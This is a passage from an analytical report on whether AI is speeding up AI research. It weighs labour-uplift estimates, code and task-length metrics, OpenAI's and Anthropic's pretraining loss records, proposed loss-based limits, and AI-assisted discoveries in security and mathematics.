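| 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
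| 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |

All these figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If it were 0.5, with equal weights and experimental compute on its old trend, even unlimited labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress, so Cotra's 2.5 to 3 times would be impossible. If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, a shortage of compute for experiments has so far slowed research less than the most sceptical models predict.

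Another explanation is that AI makes better use of the chips. If more efficient code lets a company run 1.5 times as many experiments on the same chips, a 2.5-fold speed-up requires a labour uplift of 4.2 times instead of 6.3. Cotra's simple model leaves this out, so it may overstate how much faster the researchers have become.

The third step pushes the estimate up, perhaps further than Cotra allows. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year and the returns ratio is 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration of the feedback loop. After six months at twice the usual pace, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and further progress is 1.7 times as hard. Because half of research depends on compute, maintaining the doubled pace then takes three times the labour, so the initial fourfold uplift has to grow to 12-fold. The required uplift would be 32-fold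 if algorithms had advanced at 2.5 times the usual pace for those six months, and 81-fold at three times the pace.

The labour uplift could also be much lower. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, AI caused all of it, and it began recently, then algorithmic progress must be 1.8 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of only about 3.2 times. Cotra's tenfold estimate is reasonable within this range, but the range is too wide to treat the estimate as a measurement.

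### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra finds her estimate fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's employees, who put their uplift at about 12 times. Her inference could have produced 3 or 81 instead, so its agreement with those reports is only weak confirmation.

Reported gains have risen quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The later figure of 12 times comes from informal answers and newer models, so the gain may not really have tripled since then.

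"Uplift" can also mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour uplift as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between its present AI and having no AI but employees who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay considers such an uplift very unlikely in April 2026. An employee who thinks mainly of programming could honestly report a much larger number.

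METR found a similar difference in its survey of technical workers. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same proportion applied to Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a 5.6- to 8-fold gain in value, which is still enough to double the speed of progress under Cotra's middle assumptions. Participants also estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. They expect a much steadier rise than Anthropic's staff have reported.

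### Code, research tasks and progress

The companies publish other indicators, but most of them describe the work that goes into AI research and not how fast the models improve.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. If people wrote all the rest, each engineer would have written up to 1.6 times as much as in 2024, which seems unlikely now that engineers mainly direct and review AI. Anthropic explains that the rest also includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that its system misses.

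The figure can still help to estimate how much faster researchers work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double researchers' output. If, for example, research depends equally on coding and on everything else, and either can partly replace the other, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding has a weight of only one third, output doubles. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is easy to doubt because Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code as recently as late 2025.

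The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of speed. If coding takes up a third of a project and AI instantly does 80% of it, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. At Anthropic, reviewing code became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more of it, and employees now have more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Other results in *When AI builds itself* measure research skill more directly. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The result depends heavily on how much the original program can be improved, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real training.

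Anthropic also examined research sessions to see whether Claude could choose the next step better than the researcher had. At 129 points where the researcher had taken a detour, a separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude can catch some mistakes, but the test doesn't show that it generally chooses research directions better than people do.

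In September, Anthropic proposed a more regular set of indicators (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This is riskier than extrapolating a capability index, because the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. A rising share of research done by AI also needn't mean faster progress if AI takes over tasks that people did just as quickly.

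OpenAI's best-known figure, the hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute used for AI coding, has the same limitation. It measures how much the company's researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it.

| Indicator | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding | Share rose 100-fold in six months | Input |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Eight times as much as in 2024 | Input |
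| Merged code written by Claude | More than 80% | Input |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | Fourfold in March 2026, later about 12-fold | Perceived labour uplift |
| Length of task AI can complete | Doubling time fell from seven months to four | Progress |
| Anthropic's capability index | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Progress |

The shorter doubling time for task length amounts to a 1.75-fold acceleration, close to the AECI estimate. But the examples Anthropic gave in June don't show an acceleration. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Task length therefore doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison ends before most of the acceleration that METR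 attributes to AI. Still, a baseline starting in March 2024 would include this unusually fast first year, which a longer baseline would dilute.

Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, but unlike the AECI, it leaves out everything a model learns in later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's record of this measure, published after OpenAI released its own.

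*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the available evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release, and METR's investigation has only partly changed this. Outsiders now have an independent estimate of Anthropic's pace, but they cannot repeat the calculation without the scores and dates of the company's unreleased models. They do not yet have a comparable estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

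## Records of results: pretraining loss, discoveries and mathematics

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published one of the company's internal records, the pretraining loss of its main models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of what looks like AI technique only harnesses the intelligence that comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

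Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how pretraining loss is calculated. The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.92 for a probability of 40% and 0.69 for 50%. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over every token in a test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

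OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The losses in the next table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from those losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
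| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the newer model gives the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

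### Compute, data or AI's help

Pretraining loss had been improving unusually slowly, which makes the new rate look more dramatic. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through written reasoning and training after pretraining.

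gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and had plenty of spare computing power to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not insist on this account but thinks any other explanation has to beat it.

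A rough calculation shows that catching up could explain a lot. In a standard scaling law, the part of the loss above some unavoidable floor shrinks as a power of effective compute:

loss = floor + k / (effective compute)^a

Suppose the floor is 0.5. To go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the part above the floor has to shrink from 0.41 to 0.26. That takes about 95 times the effective compute if the exponent a is 0.1, and about 9,000 times if a is 0.05. If effective compute normally grows fifteenfold a year, these increases would take 1.7 and 3.4 years. GPT-4 came out about three and a half years before the mathematical results, so the total fall might be no larger than steady progress would have produced in that time, with most of it coming late in the period. OpenAI has not published the real floor or exponent, and other plausible values would change the answer.

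The timing also suggests that AI's help was not the main cause at first. A model released in early 2026 draws on research from 2025, when other factors probably mattered more, judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic. AI could have contributed much more to the later models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Separating the causes would take information that OpenAI has not released. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. That plot still would not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated these two for public research by training small models on combinations of datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and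 better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, and that new model designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

Training data could distort OpenAI's record in particular, because the test text is code. More code in the training mix would lower the loss even if the model got no better at anything else. Mowshowitz also raises GPT-4o's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so losses per token can't be compared across tokenizers without a correction. OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

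### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Pachocki published the record partly to propose that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. One advantage of loss is that it can still measure improvement in the best models after most tests have become too easy for them. Another is that a limit on loss would cover gains from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss.

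Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he has three objections to limits based on loss. The Japanese site oaoage lists them with his examples. The most basic objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The next table gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

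| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their loss is almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, while their loss stayed about the same.

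Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its loss by adjusting its training mix or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Companies could also use the wait to develop better training methods for when the limit rises.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress a cap on pretraining loss would fail to prevent. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) rose 52% as fast at a fixed loss as they did at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, even a strict cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. A company already moving at twice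 its old pace would then slow only to its old pace.

The two kinds of measure disagreed again in 2026, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while the ECI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. This difference would affect test scores but not loss.

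So far, "seven times faster" describes one quantity at one company. It would mean seven years of AI progress in one year only if capability rose in step with falling loss, but each has improved without a matching improvement in the other. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that also covers how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

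Loss and test scores measure AI systems themselves. Another approach is to count the discoveries that people and AI systems make. In a study for METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) collected all the public records they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI, so their totals include discoveries by people who worked faster with its help. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

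"A century of progress in a decade" finds the clearest acceleration in computer security, where researchers report flaws that attackers could exploit. The last column of the table below converts each partial count for 2026 into a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
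| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

For OpenSSL and cURL, most of the additional reports mention AI or come from AI security companies. At Microsoft, only 1.3% of the 2026 reports show any sign of AI, so either most people do not record its use or much of the rise has another cause. The cURL flaws linked to AI were more often of low severity (12 of 15) than the other cURL flaws (10 of 21). Across all software, the security company VulnCheck counted 45% more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Attacks can come long after a flaw is disclosed, so this gap may narrow.

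An old program also contains a limited number of flaws, so eleven times the usual rate for half a year could mean that AI has cleared a backlog that people would have worked through over several years. This is real progress, but the rate can't reliably be extrapolated over a decade.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a probable acceleration that was hard to measure. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, almost doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better guide because mathematicians wrote them in advance. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from the five lists in the study. On one of these lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, 13 of roughly 100 problems were solved from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in the first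 seven and a half months of 2026, counting half of a two-part problem as a full solution. At the old rate, three or more solutions in that time would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so in August the evidence was still weak.

Cunningham and Rush followed seven records of progress in algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial optimisation software, and nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The biggest surprise was that none showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. In the nanoGPT contest, five improvements had been credited to AI, but they accounted for little of the total progress.

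Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because AI had already improved on the best known solutions to several other optimisation problems. They suggest secrecy as one possible explanation. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it, whereas a security flaw usually becomes public once someone fixes it. OpenAI's loss record fits this explanation, because the loss had been falling steeply for months before the company disclosed it, while results in the public contests barely improved.

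One of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed substantially. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Its best known value fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.3713 by 2024. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that lowers it to 2.25, and a proof in November that it can go no lower.

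The Millennium Prize problems, seven questions chosen in 2000, were too few for the August study to measure a trend. Mathematicians had solved one of them in 26 years. AI has since solved two more within about three months: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

### How many years a solved problem is worth

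How long a problem was open is not a reliable measure of how many years of progress its solution represents. Paul Erdős posed the unit distance conjecture in 1946, and an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, 80 years later. The Jacobian conjecture, a statement about systems of polynomial equations, dates from 1939. After 87 years, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable, found a counterexample showing that it is false in three or more dimensions. The exponent of matrix multiplication had been an open question for 57 years. Adding these periods together would count the three results as 224 years of progress in less than one year.

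This sum counts the same years several times. Mathematicians were working on all three problems in parallel, along with thousands of others, many of which they solved in the meantime. The age of a problem is also a poor guide to how much longer people would have needed to solve it. A conjecture can stay open for 80 years because it is very hard or because hardly anyone tries it, and people might have settled it the following year without AI.

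Two reasonable ways of counting AI's contribution to Green's list give very different results. Mathematicians were solving about 2% of its open problems each year, so the expected wait for any one problem was roughly another 50 years. If AI solves one of these problems today, that answer arrives about 50 years early. But mathematicians normally solved a problem on the list every six or seven months, so the same result advances progress on the whole list by only about half a year. The second count is the relevant one for a benchmark such as a century in a decade. AI would have to solve about 19 problems a year from the list to reach ten times the old rate, and the list would run out within about five years.

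Measuring the size of an advance is no more reliable. Lowering the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25 would have taken about 990 years at the pace of 1990 to 2024, but only six at the pace of 1969 to 1990. Progress on a single hard problem comes in jumps, so neither figure is a sensible forecast of what people would have done. The exponent also describes only how the number of arithmetic operations grows for extremely large matrices, so a lower one does not by itself speed up the calculations inside today's AI models.

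On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The number of solved problems was a reasonably good proxy for mathematical understanding while people had to develop new ideas to solve them. Many famous problems mattered mainly because mathematicians expected the attempt to produce new theories. If AI finds a counterexample that anyone can check in minutes, as with the Jacobian conjecture, mathematicians learn that the statement is false but may not learn why. Some will develop new theories by studying the counterexample, but this takes human time. The number of solved problems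 could therefore rise tenfold while understanding grows much more slowly.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The mathematical results have also changed some people's expectations about AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months.

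Patel begins with how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2024, it could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and two years later it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is much better at some parts of mathematics than others, and quotes Ord's judgement that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. He replies that AI solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem, without those abilities.

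He agrees with the Fields medallists that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, so working through long lists of conjectures has limited value there. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe gives a better model, and they can use one that works without knowing why. The narrow skill that AI has shown in mathematics would therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

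Patel also thinks useful AI research is often a matter of persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the Transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper. Several researchers had already used attention, its central mechanism. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Patel and Han's study adds some support for Patel's view, because much of the improvement in training data came from changes that an AI system could try and measure.

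The comparison between formal proofs and training recipes is weakest in how much work it takes to check them. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, and a wrong attempt wastes little more than the time spent on it. To check a training recipe, a company has to train a model. Small experiments are practical, but they would have understated the Transformer's advantage, which was much larger at scale. An AI system that combined all the right ideas two years early might still have needed a large training run to see how good the result was.

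The public algorithm records also fit poorly with Patel's prediction. The nanoGPT contest is the kind of AI research he describes, with a clear score, attempts that take few resources and plenty of known ideas to combine. By August, people had put a lot of AI effort into it and made little progress. In Epoch AI's October test, two models failed to match a recent human training method. Patel could answer that mathematics looked much the same shortly before it accelerated. The record for the matrix exponent, for example, fell suddenly after barely moving for decades. Another year of nanoGPT results would test his prediction fairly directly.

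Ord's objection implies a limit on how much AI can speed up mathematics, even though AI is very good at proof. If choosing questions and building theories took up half of the work, even instant proofs would at most double the field's speed. The objection matters less in AI research as long as companies already know what they want to improve, such as the cost of training. It would matter more once they had used up the known ideas and needed a new kind of system.

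A speed-up in mathematics is better evidence for a software feedback loop than for a century of progress across all technology. AI's strengths have already carried over to security research, where a computer can quickly test whether an attack works. Most questions in biology can't be tested this way, because an idea about a disease still has to go through slow experiments, however quickly AI comes up with it.
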